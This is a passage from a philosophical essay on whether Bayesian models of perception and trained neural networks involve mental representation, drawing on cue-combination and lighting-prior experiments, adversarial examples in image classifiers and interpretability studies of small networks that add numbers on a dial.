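Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people combine the senses like this. Four people judged the height of a virtual ridge, about 55 millimeters tall, which they saw in a mirror through stereo glasses and felt between finger and thumb using two force-feedback devices. The researchers first measured each sense alone by asking which of two ridges was taller. By touch, people needed a height difference of about 8.5 percent to answer correctly 84 percent of the time. By sight they needed only 4 percent, but the threshold rose to 20 percent as the researchers scattered the display's dots in depth. These thresholds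 are proportional to the standard deviation of each sense's estimates, so sight should get about 82 percent of the weight with a clean display and 15 percent with the noisiest one.

Ernst and Banks then made some ridges look up to 6 millimeters taller or shorter than they felt, and none of the participants noticed the mismatch. If a ridge looks 58 millimeters tall and feels 52, the rule predicts that people will judge it equal to an ordinary ridge of about 56.9 millimeters when the display is clean, and of about 52.9 when it is very noisy. People's matches were close to these predictions, and they told heights apart better with both senses than with either one, by about the predicted amount. The noise varied at random from trial to trial, so they must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each ridge was present.

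A prior that isn't flat works like an additional cue. Rescorla describes a model by Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson in which the visual system's prior favors slow speeds. Suppose this prior is a bell curve centered on 0 with a variance of 4, and the speed measured from the image is 10. If the measurement has a variance of 1, the estimate is 8. If low contrast raises that variance to 4, the estimate falls to 5. This explains why low-contrast patterns seem to move more slowly than high-contrast ones, and the same prior accounts for several other motion illusions.

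### Moving the light

The prior in the first example, that light usually comes from above, can change within hours. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, showed people shaded disks turned to various angles and asked whether each was convex or concave. From the answers, they inferred the light direction each person's visual system assumed, which was roughly overhead. People then touched the disks, which felt convex or concave as if the light came from 30 degrees to one side of that direction. When they later judged disks by sight alone, their assumed direction had shifted toward the trained one. It had also shifted in an untrained task, judging the lightness of a picture resembling a folded card.

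Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, studied the training more closely and fitted a Bayesian model to each person's answers. Let $\theta$ be the direction of a disk's bright side, $\mu$ the direction from which the system most expects light, and $\kappa$ the strength of that expectation. If we ignore any general preference for convex shapes, the model reduces to

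$$\frac{P(\text{convex})}{P(\text{concave})} = \frac{p(\text{light from } \theta)}{p(\text{light from } \theta + 180^\circ)} = e^{2\kappa\cos(\theta-\mu)}.$$

When $\kappa$ is 2 and $\mu$ is at the top, a disk whose bright side points 100 degrees clockwise from the top looks convex a third of the time. If training moves $\mu$ 30 degrees clockwise, the same disk looks convex about 80 percent of the time. On average, the fitted models accounted for 92 percent of the variance in people's answers.

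Eleven people trained by touch, in sessions that alternated blocks of 112 training trials with tests by sight alone, and showed a significant shift on the first day. Those who trained for a second day and returned over the following week still showed it, even though they had spent the time between in ordinary light. Another eleven people had the same training but viewed the disks with both eyes, so they could see the true shape from the start of each trial. They had more information than the first group but learned much less. A third group of ten trained without touch. They saw the disks in depth only when touch would have revealed the shape, and they learned as much as the first group. Adams and colleagues conclude that the system changes most readily when new evidence contradicts what a person has just seen, which they call the "oops" factor.

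### Whether the brain contains a prior

These experiments show that people behave as if they had priors and likelihoods. Block (2018), in *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?*, doubts that such behavior shows that perception represents probabilities. Rescorla discusses a later example of Block's, in which experimenters divided the roots of each pea plant between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, steady in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when the average was high and more in the variable pot when it was low. Decision theory also recommends gambling when it is the only way to survive, but a pea plant has no nervous system with which to represent the odds.

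Rescorla replies that nobody has a Bayesian model of root growth that specifies a prior and predicts measurements in detail, whereas models of perception do both. He also argues that if the visual system has a prior about lighting, we can understand why retraining shifts its outputs toward a new lighting direction, but that the shift has no obvious explanation if the system only behaves as if it had one. Rewards can't explain every such case either. In one study, people walked a virtual path and then tried to reproduce its length. Their estimates drifted toward the average length in that session, even though they got no feedback once a few practice trials were over.

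Block replies that whatever simulates the effect of a prior might also simulate a change of prior. That is possible, but then something in the brain must shift as $\mu$ shifts, affect answers as $\mu$ does, and stay shifted for days. Those conditions are most of what a realist about priors claims.

Neuroscientists have not yet established how the brain encodes probabilities. According to Rescorla, they have biologically plausible proposals of two main kinds, but none is well confirmed. In *sampling* schemes, some quantity, such as a neuron's membrane potential, fluctuates over time, and the more probable a hypothesis is, the more often the quantity takes values that stand for it. In *parametric* schemes, neural activity fixes a few numbers, such as a mean and a variance, that determine the whole probability distribution. In one such scheme, each neuron has a preferred value. The mean is the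 average of these values, weighted by how many spikes each neuron fires, and the variance is inversely proportional to the total number of spikes.

Under this scheme, a brain could combine sight and touch by adding spikes. Suppose the variance is 40 divided by the number of spikes. Neurons for touch fire 10 spikes, centered on a height of 10, and neurons for sight fire 40, centered on 14. These encode the variances of 4 and 1 from the example above. If a third population adds the two patterns together, neuron by neuron, it fires 50 spikes, which have a mean of (10 × 10 + 40 × 14)/50, or 13.2, and encode a variance of 40/50, or 0.8. Ernst and Banks suggested a different mechanism, in which the brain multiplies the two populations' responses, and they pointed out that the brain wouldn't need to calculate any variances explicitly. So even if people combine cues exactly as Bayes' theorem requires,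 the brain need not contain a separate state for every quantity in the theorem.

### Speeds and sizes, or numbers

Someone could accept that priors are real and still deny that they are about anything. Rescorla's case for content depends on how psychologists tell one prior from another. The same bell curve over the real numbers could describe a prior over speeds or a prior over sizes. A theorist who switches from meters per second to feet per second also has to draw a different curve for the same prior, because 10 meters per second is 32.8 feet per second. Rescorla concludes that neither the numbers nor the curves are psychologically real. The assignment of credence to speeds does not change with the unit, and the theory identifies the prior by the speeds it concerns.

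Explanations that cite the prior also refer to speeds. Rescorla's favorite example comes from navigation. People who steer toward a remembered spot in a virtual landscape often go past it. According to an older theory, this happens because of a leaky integrator, like the faulty versions of the eye-position circuit. The running total of distance leaks, so people think they have covered less ground than they have. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people instead expect to be moving slowly and therefore underestimate their speed. The two theories make different predictions for when the ground has fewer visible features, which makes motion harder to see. The expectation should then have more influence, so people should go further past the spot, whereas the leak should be unaffected. In the experiment, people did go further. Rescorla doesn't think anyone could keep this explanation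 without saying that the prior is about speed, and he knows of no theory that explains the results as well without appealing to content. He adds that people can overshoot a place only if they are trying to reach it, so even the description of what needs explaining involves content.

Rescorla had criticized Egan on similar grounds in 2015, and Egan replied in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. In passages that Rescorla quotes, Egan writes that Bayesian models, to the extent that they describe how the brain works, specify the mathematical function that a mechanism computes and have "no representational commitments, in the relevant sense". She finds the point about units puzzling, because saying that a brain approximates Bayesian inference does not imply that it uses meters per second, just as saying that a device adds does not imply that it writes its sums in base 10.

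This is a fair answer to the argument from units. If we restate the cue-combination example in millimeters, the estimates are 100 and 140 and the variances are 400 and 100. The combined estimate is 132, with a variance of 80. The numbers all change, but sight still gets 80 percent of the weight. The theory can therefore attribute a way of weighting signals without attributing any particular numbers, much as one can call a gate's behavior additive whatever its states stand for. But the weights would be the same if the two signals concerned loudness. So what stays the same when the units change includes a structure that isn't specific to size, and Rescorla needs a further reason to think that the explanation depends on the signals' being *about* size.

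Rescorla's case is stronger on internal states. Egan denies that accepting a Bayesian model commits anyone to internal states or to causal processes that operate on them. This is defensible for Ernst and Banks's model, since they measured inputs and outputs and did not specify the mechanism, but it is much less plausible for models with a prior that experience can change. Rescorla goes too far, though, when he attributes to Egan the general doctrine that computational models mention only inputs and outputs. As Egan describes it, the theory proper also contains algorithms and the structures they maintain, so her general view allows it to include a stored prior.

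### A reply on Egan's behalf

Rescorla complains that Egan doesn't work through a single Bayesian model to show how one could identify its priors without saying what they represent. Her defenders can do this for shape from shading by following her treatment of edge detection, though this goes beyond what she says about Bayesian models. The function takes the direction of the shading and a stored quantity, $\mu$, and gives the probability of a convex response. The structure is whatever stores $\mu$ in the brain. In the ecological component, the theorist states that light usually comes from overhead and that the side of a bump facing the light is brighter. These facts explain why a system with $\mu$ near the top usually gives the response that matches the shape in front of it. The theorist identifies $\mu$ by what changes it and what it affects, without having to say that it represents the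 direction of light.

A similar explanation works for navigation. A process scales down the signal from visible motion, more so when the signal is noisy. The scaled-down signal feeds a running total, and the person stops when the total reaches a certain level, by which point they have gone past the remembered spot. This explains where people stop and why they go farther when motion is harder to see, but not why stopping there counts as missing a goal.

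Rescorla could reply that this theory is still a sketch. Nobody knows which structure stores $\mu$, so researchers currently identify it as the prior about lighting. Egan can call this label a placeholder, but then the theory proper for most Bayesian models has yet to be written. The models that now predict people's judgments well are stated in terms of lighting and speed, and Egan's claim that a finished theory could omit those terms is partly a forecast.

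Rescorla says that credences attach to hypotheses, but he leaves open what the hypotheses are. They might be sets of possible worlds, sets of physical magnitudes such as speeds, or, as he prefers, sets of mental representations. If each mental representation has a vehicle, however, a defender of Egan can attach the credences to the vehicles and describe how the vehicles influence one another. Rescorla would then have to show that psychologists need to sort the vehicles by content even when they know how the vehicles interact.

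### Orlandi's ecological reading

In *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, Orlandi denies that priors are representations but accepts that percepts are. When someone sees a bump, for example, the percept represents a bump, but the "assumption" that light comes from above is a bias in the process that produces the percept, which Orlandi doesn't consider a real inference. The visual system developed in surroundings where light mostly came from above, so it came to produce percepts of bumps in response to images that are bright at the top. Orlandi thinks Bayesian models alone don't explain how the visual system arrives at one percept from an ambiguous image, because they don't explain why it has these priors and considers these hypotheses. Explaining that requires studying the statistics of natural scenes.

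In response to this kind of complaint, Rescorla argues that every theory leaves something unexplained. Darwin, for example, explained evolution without knowing how heredity worked. This is a good defense of Bayesian models as explanations, but it doesn't show that a prior is a representation. *Literal Perceptual Inference* challenges Orlandi more directly by arguing that inference can be unconscious, and that the structure of the representations involved doesn't in general distinguish inference from mere association. If so, the simplicity of a process doesn't prove that it isn't an inference.

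Orlandi's reading fits some facts about lighting well. Morgenstern, Murray and Harris (2011), in *The human visual system's assumption that light comes from above is weak*, point out that light comes from overhead only on average, and that most images contain evidence against overhead light, such as shadows showing that the light comes from one side. A weak bias suits such surroundings. But a Bayesian could describe the same bias as a broad prior that strong evidence easily outweighs.

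Orlandi's position is also less stable than Egan's in one respect, because Orlandi has to explain why the percept represents a bump but the state behind it doesn't represent the light. Both states correlate with something in the scene, and both affect what happens next. Egan and Rescorla each treat the two states alike.

### What the training changed

According to Rescorla, the training shifted the lighting direction that the visual system treats as most probable from overhead to further to one side. Orlandi can say that a bias moved, since a bias that comes from experience need not be permanent. A defender of Egan would say that $\mu$ changed, but she should not say that the system now computes a different function. Egan classifies mechanisms by the functions they compute, so that would mean a few hours of touching disks gave a person a new kind of visual mechanism. She should instead treat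 $\mu$ as a second argument of a single function. But then $\mu$ must be an internal state, and Egan denied that Bayesian models are committed to this.

The lightness task looks like the best evidence for Rescorla. The shape judgments alone don't show whether people learned something about light or only learned that disks with a bright side at a certain angle are bumps. If they learned about light, their judgments of other things that depend on light should change too, and their judgments of the folded card did. So the two candidate contents led to different predictions, and the results matched the one based on light.

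But the two contents also correspond to two causal hypotheses. Either the training changed a structure that serves only judgments about disks, or it changed one that the process for judging lightness also uses. The second hypothesis predicts the result without mentioning representation. A theorist would still need a reason to look at lightness rather than, say, the pitch of a voice. The direction of light affects both how a bump is shaded and how bright each side of a folded card is, and a defender of Egan can put this fact about the environment in the ecological component. With Rescorla's description, the theorist just reaches the prediction in fewer steps.

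Another test found no transfer to visual search. Champion and Adams (2007), in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, trained people by sight and touch, then had them judge shapes and search for a shaded object among others. Their assumption about lighting changed in the shape judgments but not in the search. If the visual system used a single prior about where light comes from, search should have changed too. Rescorla can say that there are several priors about lighting, or that search doesn't depend on the one that changed. A defender of Egan can say that search uses a different structure. The defender has less to explain away, but only because Egan's theory gave no reason to expect a change in search.

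The group that saw the true shapes from the start poses a problem for the simplest version of Rescorla's account. These people encountered the same combinations of shading and shape as the group that trained by touch alone, so if priors just come to match the surroundings, they should have learned at least as much. Both sides have to add a rule for learning, and neither has reason to predict the one that Adams and colleagues propose. That rule is stated in terms of mistakes, which a defender of content may welcome, but the system changes when touch conflicts with sight, whichever of them is right. The disks were virtual, and the researchers decided which of them would feel convex, so they could have used the same method to replace an accurate percept with an inaccurate one.

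## How a gloss can account for error

An experimenter who trains people to see the wrong shape needs a standard for calling a percept wrong. Philosophers treat the possibility of error as a test of whether something represents. Egan quotes Dretske's view that only a system that can misrepresent has "something approximating meaning". Her own account seems likely to fail this test because an observer adds the gloss, much as someone might decide that a cloud represents a camel. The cloud makes no mistake when it drifts into another shape.

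Egan nevertheless wants to allow for misrepresentation. She says it can happen when a mechanism works normally in surroundings where its work does not help, or when the mechanism breaks.

### Working normally in the wrong surroundings

In an Ames room, one back corner is much farther from the viewer than the other. The walls and floor slope so that, through a peephole, they produce the same image as an ordinary room. Suppose two people, each 1.8 meters tall, stand in the corners, one 3 meters from the viewer and the other 6. The farther person's image is half as tall as the nearer person's. The visual system treats both corners as 3 meters away, so the farther person looks 0.9 meters tall. The visual system is working normally, and it will judge heights correctly in an ordinary room.

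Egan treats errors in dim light in the same way. A shadow may cause the visual system to construct the structure EDGE while the mechanism computes the same function as always. A theorist whose gloss assigns the content "edge" will say the mechanism has misrepresented a shadow as an edge. In Egan's words, misrepresentation is "something we attribute to the device" when it does its usual mathematical task but fails at the cognitive one. The standard of success comes from the ability the theorist set out to explain, such as seeing what is where.

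In the summary of her book, Egan distinguishes accuracy from error slightly differently. A run of the process is accurate if the structure's normal stimulus conditions cause it, and mistaken otherwise. This test can disagree with the 2014 one. People regularly see low-contrast patterns as moving too slowly, and low contrast is a normal condition, so the summary's test would count this misperception as accurate. The 2014 test gives the better result, because a driver who misjudges another car's speed in fog has failed at the task however common fog is.

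### A broken mechanism

Egan's example of a malfunction is a hand that overshoots a cup because the motor system miscalculated the difference vector. In a passage that Facchin quotes, she calls this "a perfectly good explanation of motor control failure". If the correct vector is (20, 15) and the mechanism produces (24, 18), the hand travels 30 units instead of 25. Facchin points out that such explanations depend on a pattern in which the overshoot gets worse as the computed vector gets larger, and the hand stops short if the vector is too small.

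Facchin adds that a miscalculation explains a missed cup only if the numbers stand for something relevant to reaching. If a brain region miscomputed the square root of 75, that would not explain the miss unless 75 was, say, an estimate of depth. Egan can reply that the difference vector is relevant because its vehicle causes the arm to move.

It is harder to say what makes (24, 18) a miscalculation. If the seven-wire adder's output wire for the ones is stuck at low, the device still produces 100 when given 53 and 47, but it produces 98 instead of 99 when given 53 and 46. By Egan's definition of computing, it now perfectly computes another function, which adds two numbers and rounds any odd sum down by one. Its present workings don't determine whether it is adding incorrectly or computing this other function correctly.

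Egan refers to the gap between competence and performance, which suggests that the right function is the one the device usually computes. But an adder might leave the factory with its wire already stuck, and then the function it usually computes would not be addition. Brains raise a further difficulty because, on Mace and Roskies's account, researchers revise the vehicle, the content and the function together. If a cell's output departs from subtraction, they can conclude either that the cell made an error or that it was never subtracting.

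The ecological component offers a better answer. Addition is the function that gives shoppers the right total, and subtraction is the one that brings the hand to the cup. On this view, a mechanism malfunctions if its own condition stops it from computing the function that would be enough for the ability. The drawback is that the standard for a malfunction comes from the ability, as it does in the Ames room, rather than from the mathematical description.

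A person who leaves the Ames room judges heights correctly again because the room caused the error, whereas the adder's error comes from a stuck wire and would persist in another shop. But whether something counts as an error can still depend on the setting, as the goldfish in the planetarium show. After training, their eyes drifted outward in the dark as if the integrator's feedback were too strong, but the same drift would have helped to keep the image steady among the moving spots.

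### Borrowed standards

If theorists choose the ability that sets the standard for error, error seems to be a feature of their description and not of the system. Whether a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a metal pellet would then depend on which gloss a theorist chose for the frog's state.

Egan can answer that choosing a standard doesn't determine whether anything meets it. A harbormaster expecting a particular ship decides what depth counts as too shallow, but not how deep the water is. Similarly, the frog gets no food from the pellet, regardless of who is watching. This makes a gloss about flies less arbitrary than one about camels in the clouds. But going hungry is only a failure, and not every failure is a misrepresentation, since a heart that stops beating has also failed without being wrong about anything.

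Realists look for the missing standard in the system's history. On Shea's account, the frog's state represents food because food explains why the behavior succeeded in the past, so the state is inaccurate when a pellet triggers it, whether or not anyone studies the frog. Orlandi similarly holds that the standard is what a state is designed to represent in its system. Realists still disagree about which responses are mistakes. If a toad strikes at a strip of cardboard that moves like a worm, it misrepresents the cardboard on Shea's account but not on Neander's, which bases content on what the cells respond to.

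Chomsky would leave error out of science altogether. Egan reports that he thinks talk of misperception, or of systems "solving problems", reflects our parochial interests and belongs to our culture's "ethnoscience". Egan agrees that such notions are not part of the theory proper, but she thinks science needs them. She says that biologists study life even though the distinction between living and nonliving things looks as arbitrary, from the standpoint of fundamental physics, as the distinction between reasoning well and making errors.

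She also observes that researchers use patterns of success and failure as evidence. Randy Gallistel concluded from such patterns that the desert ant keeps a record of its position. Chomsky could use the same evidence without calling anything a failure, by reporting only how far and in which direction a displaced ant runs. He would have more trouble saying what ability the theory explains, since finding the nest is something an ant can fail to do.

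### How a tiny change fools a classifier

Facchin thinks one kind of error defeats Egan's account. A deep classifier is a network with many layers that takes in an image as a list of numbers and gives a probability for each label on a fixed list. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too slight for people to notice can make such a network mislabel an image. Researchers call the altered images *adversarial examples*. They don't normally fool people, though Facchin cites evidence that they can when people have very little time to look.

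Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, show that a very simple classifier has the same weakness. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. It answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. In a typical picture of a cat, each input differs from its average by 0.02 in the direction of its weight, which gives a score of 2. In a typical picture of a dog, the differences go the other way and the score is −2. Now shift every input of a dog picture by 0.05 in the direction of its weight. The score changes by

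$$\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i = 1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 5.$$

The score rises from −2 to 3, so the classifier outputs "cat", with more confidence than it does for a typical cat. If the shifts had random directions, they would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.16. With 10,000 inputs, shifts of 0.005 would be enough to add 5 to the score.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. Shifts of 0.25 per pixel raised the rate to 99 percent. To attack a deep network, they calculated from its weights how a small change in each input would affect its error, then shifted each input in the direction that increased the error. They changed one network's label for a photograph with shifts no bigger than the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file records.

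### Facchin's argument

Facchin argues that a function can explain a system's failures only if the failures vary with the numbers, as the overshoot varies with the vector. He finds no such correlation in image classifiers. An image that fools one classifier often fools others in the same way, even when they have different weights and numbers of layers, so the same errors occur with different mathematical contents. Adversarial examples also surprised researchers who already knew what function their networks computed.

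He adds that the explanations researchers have proposed rely on cognitive content. Zhou and Firestone, for example, found that people could guess a machine's label for an altered image far more often than chance. They suggested that classifiers fail to distinguish looking like something from looking to *be* something. A person can see that a plush toy looks like a tiger without taking it for one. Egan sometimes treats content as a placeholder for a function nobody has identified yet, but she can't do that here because engineers chose the function they built the classifier to compute.

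### A reply from the mathematics

A defender of Egan should begin by pointing out that a classifier given an adversarial example computes its usual function on an unusual input and fails at the task without miscalculating, much as the visual system does in an Ames room. The classifier need not contain a numerical error as large as the failure.

The researchers' surprise is weak evidence, because people can know a function without having worked out its consequences. People often make adversarial examples by calculating from the weights, so the mathematical description predicts particular errors in detail.

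*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why the same image fools different networks. It is based on *superposition*, which occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a network must identify the largest of four inputs but can store only two numbers. It stores $a = x_1 - x_3$ and $b = x_2 - x_4$, then picks the largest of $a$, $b$, $-a$ and $-b$. This usually works if most inputs are zero. For the inputs (1, 0.8, 0, 0), $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.8, so the network correctly picks the first input. If an attacker raises the third input to 0.3, $a$ falls to 0.7 and the network picks the second input, although the first is still the largest.

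Another network could store $a + b$ and $a - b$ and recover $a$ and $b$ from them. It would compute the same function with different weights and stored numbers, and the same change would cause it to err. A network that stored $x_1 - x_4$ and $x_2 - x_3$ would still answer correctly after that change. So whether an attack transfers depends on how the features interfere with one another, which a mathematical description can specify. The properties that two networks share despite their different weights are like the facts about temperature that hold in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

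Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks of this kind from different random starting points. When the inputs varied independently, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred between networks. When correlations in the data linked all the inputs, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98 percent transferred. When a network had room to keep all its features separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

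These results also answer Facchin's claim that facts about the environment can't help. Facchin's reason is that attacks still transfer between networks with different training sets, but different sets of photographs can contain the same correlations. When Stevinson and colleagues changed the correlations, transfer changed greatly. An ecological component for a classifier could therefore describe the patterns in its training data.

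The evidence from real images is weaker. In classifiers for ten kinds of object, the interference pattern predicted the structure of attacks well when the last stage had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is always the cause.

Zhou and Firestone's proposal also doesn't need content. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list cannot answer "looks like a tiger but isn't one" because that answer isn't among its possible outputs.

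### Why such images exist

Researchers have not agreed on a general explanation for why deep networks mislabel altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like a linear classifier. As some support for this, they found that when a deep network and a simple linear one both mislabeled an altered image, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deep networks are highly nonlinear even near an input, and less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions.

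Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers rely on patterns that do predict the labels but that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers. With labels $y$ of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average, and robust if it stays positive on average after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. In the cats and dogs example, each input is useful but not robust, because a shift of 0.05 is larger than the difference of 0.02.

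To test this, they altered photographs so that a classifier mislabeled them, then trained a new network on the altered photographs with the classifier's wrong labels. To a person, the training set looked completely mislabeled. Yet the new network did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

Some adversarial examples don't fit this account. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish those that exploit such features from "bugs", which exploit quirks of one network's weights. They made images designed to fool one network but not others trained in the same way. After random flips, crops and small rotations, the network labeled about 86 percent of these images correctly, while about 95 percent of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label.

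Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead examine all the images that a network confidently puts in one class. For small images made of 3,072 numbers, these varied along about 3,060 dimensions in a standard network, whereas natural images of a class varied along at most about 20. The network's "cat" region therefore fills so much of the space that any picture of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those harder to fool had regions with fewer dimensions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that the average squared change needed to fool a classifier on one set of images fell about fifteenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. The study does not establish whether geometry, the data or the networks caused the fall.

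Facchin is therefore right that knowing a network's function has not yet given researchers a complete explanation. But these proposals concern weights, dimensions and correlations, and none of them requires the network to represent a cat. Human judgment becomes relevant when somebody calls the network's label wrong. As Facchin notes, Ilyas and colleagues define robustness using a human notion of similarity, and they call the vulnerability "human-centric". In *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), an adversarial example for a linear classifier involves a second function, the ground truth, whose output stays the same when the classifier's output changes. For photographs, the ground truth normally comes from human judgment.

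A realist could say that training supplies the standard for error instead, by giving the network a learned function. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on altered photographs is a problem for this view. It was trained to answer "cat" to certain pictures of dogs, so it performs its learned function when it gives that answer to another such picture. On this view, a network with ordinary training that gives the same answer to the same picture has made a mistake. The realist can accept this difference, but most people who looked at the picture would call both answers wrong, though they might call both right if they wanted a detector for altered images.

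## Whether a trained network's known function explains its behavior

People may dispute whether a classifier's label is wrong, but not the arithmetic that produced it, because an engineer can print every number in a trained network and repeat its calculations step by step. Nobody can do this for a brain. On Egan's account, a theory of an ability specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, so knowing a trained network's calculations may seem to provide the main part of a theory of its abilities.

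The function takes one list of numbers to another. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear step, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with one such step computes

$$\mathbf{y} = V\max(0,\; W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}),$$

where training sets the matrices $W$ and $V$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$. Without the nonlinear step, any number of layers would amount to a single matrix plus constants. Language models add *attention*, which mixes the vectors for different words in proportions that depend on the vectors themselves. They take in a text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and output a score for every token that could come next.

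### A network that computes exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 when neither or both are. A network with two hidden units can compute it:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2.$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
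| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The top four rows give exclusive-or, but the formulas also cover every other pair of numbers. The output depends only on the sum of the inputs. It climbs from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, and then falls at the same rate.

Different weights can give the same function. If we double the weights into $h_1$ and halve its weight in the last step, no output changes. A different network, $y=\max(0,x_1-x_2)+\max(0,x_2-x_1)$, also computes exclusive-or on 0 and 1. But for the pair (0.5, 0.5) it outputs 0, while the original outputs 1. Whether the two networks compute the same function depends on which inputs we count, much as the function of Shagrir's gates depended on how we grouped their voltages.

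Suppose the original network controls the light on a staircase with a switch at each end. Its function is *known*, because anyone can calculate $y$ from the formulas. It is also *understood*, because for inputs of 0 and 1 it is exclusive-or, and logicians know its consequences. For example, changing either input always changes the output. And the function is *explanatory*, given that people want to change the light from either end and that the switches have no halfway position. Someone could know the formulas without noticing that they give exclusive-or. Someone could also understand exclusive-or but find the network wired to an alarm that should sound whenever at least one of two doors is open. Even if the network computed exclusive-or correctly, the alarm would stay silent when both doors were open.

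### What a list of weights leaves out

Egan requires more than a known function to explain a network's behavior. The function has to come from a "toolbox" of functions that people already understand, and her ecological component has to explain why computing it is enough for success. A list of weights makes the function known, because it determines the output for every input in any surroundings, but it meets neither condition.

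This is awkward for Egan, because her best argument for mathematical descriptions was that they predict what a mechanism would do in circumstances that never arise. A list of a trained network's weights does this better than any formula in neuroscience. If prediction were enough for explanation, trained networks would be the best explained systems in cognitive science. But in the blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that the strategies a model learns are "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

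So understanding must have some value apart from prediction. It lets people reach conclusions about many cases without calculating each one. But whether a function is understood depends on how much mathematics people know, which can change while the mechanism stays the same. Egan accepts something like this when she says that even mathematical content has a pragmatic rationale. Her theory proper then depends on human knowledge in one respect, because a correct list of weights becomes a good theory only when somebody recognizes what it computes.

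### Addition on a dial

Exclusive-or is addition on a dial with two positions, where 1 + 1 comes back to 0. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add on a dial with 113 positions. The network had roughly 225,000 weights and trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorized the answers for those pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too.

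The researchers worked out how. The network turns each number $a$ into an angle, $2\pi k a/113$, for each of five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It then combines the angles for the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(u+v)=\cos u\cos v-\sin u\sin v,$$

and gives each candidate answer $c$ a score close to

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

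where the $\alpha_k$ are constants.

Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer, but with a single value of $k$, some wrong answers would also have a cosine close to 1. With $k=14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, almost a full turn. With $k=35$, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.99, so using both values rules it out.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. The formula explained 95 percent of the variance in the scores, and when they used it in place of the real scores, the network's error on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. When they instead removed the ten directions of neural activity that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than if it had given every answer equal probability. The formula fits the network imperfectly, which is the kind of idealization Egan allows. Only 433 of the 512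 neurons closely follow a single value of $k$, and the formula does the task slightly better than the network.

The algorithm also explains why the network succeeds on pairs absent from its training data, since angles add in the same way for every pair. The weights had been available throughout training, including while the network was only memorizing. Once they knew the five values of $k$, Nanda and colleagues found that the algorithm had been forming gradually, well before the network's answers to new pairs improved. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses this network to show that such methods can reveal both which algorithm a network learns and how it learns it.

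### One function, several algorithms

Similar networks don't always add in this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers on a dial with 59 positions, and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they held constant. Both always gave the right answer. The standard transformer added angles, as on a clock, while the other found the point halfway between the two numbers and identified which slice of the circle, or "pizza", it lay in.

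The halfway point is uninformative when the numbers are opposite. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. A Pizza network should therefore be less confident about numbers that are nearly opposite, and the network with fixed attention was. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle of numbers inside that network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. Many other networks did not arrange the numbers in circles.

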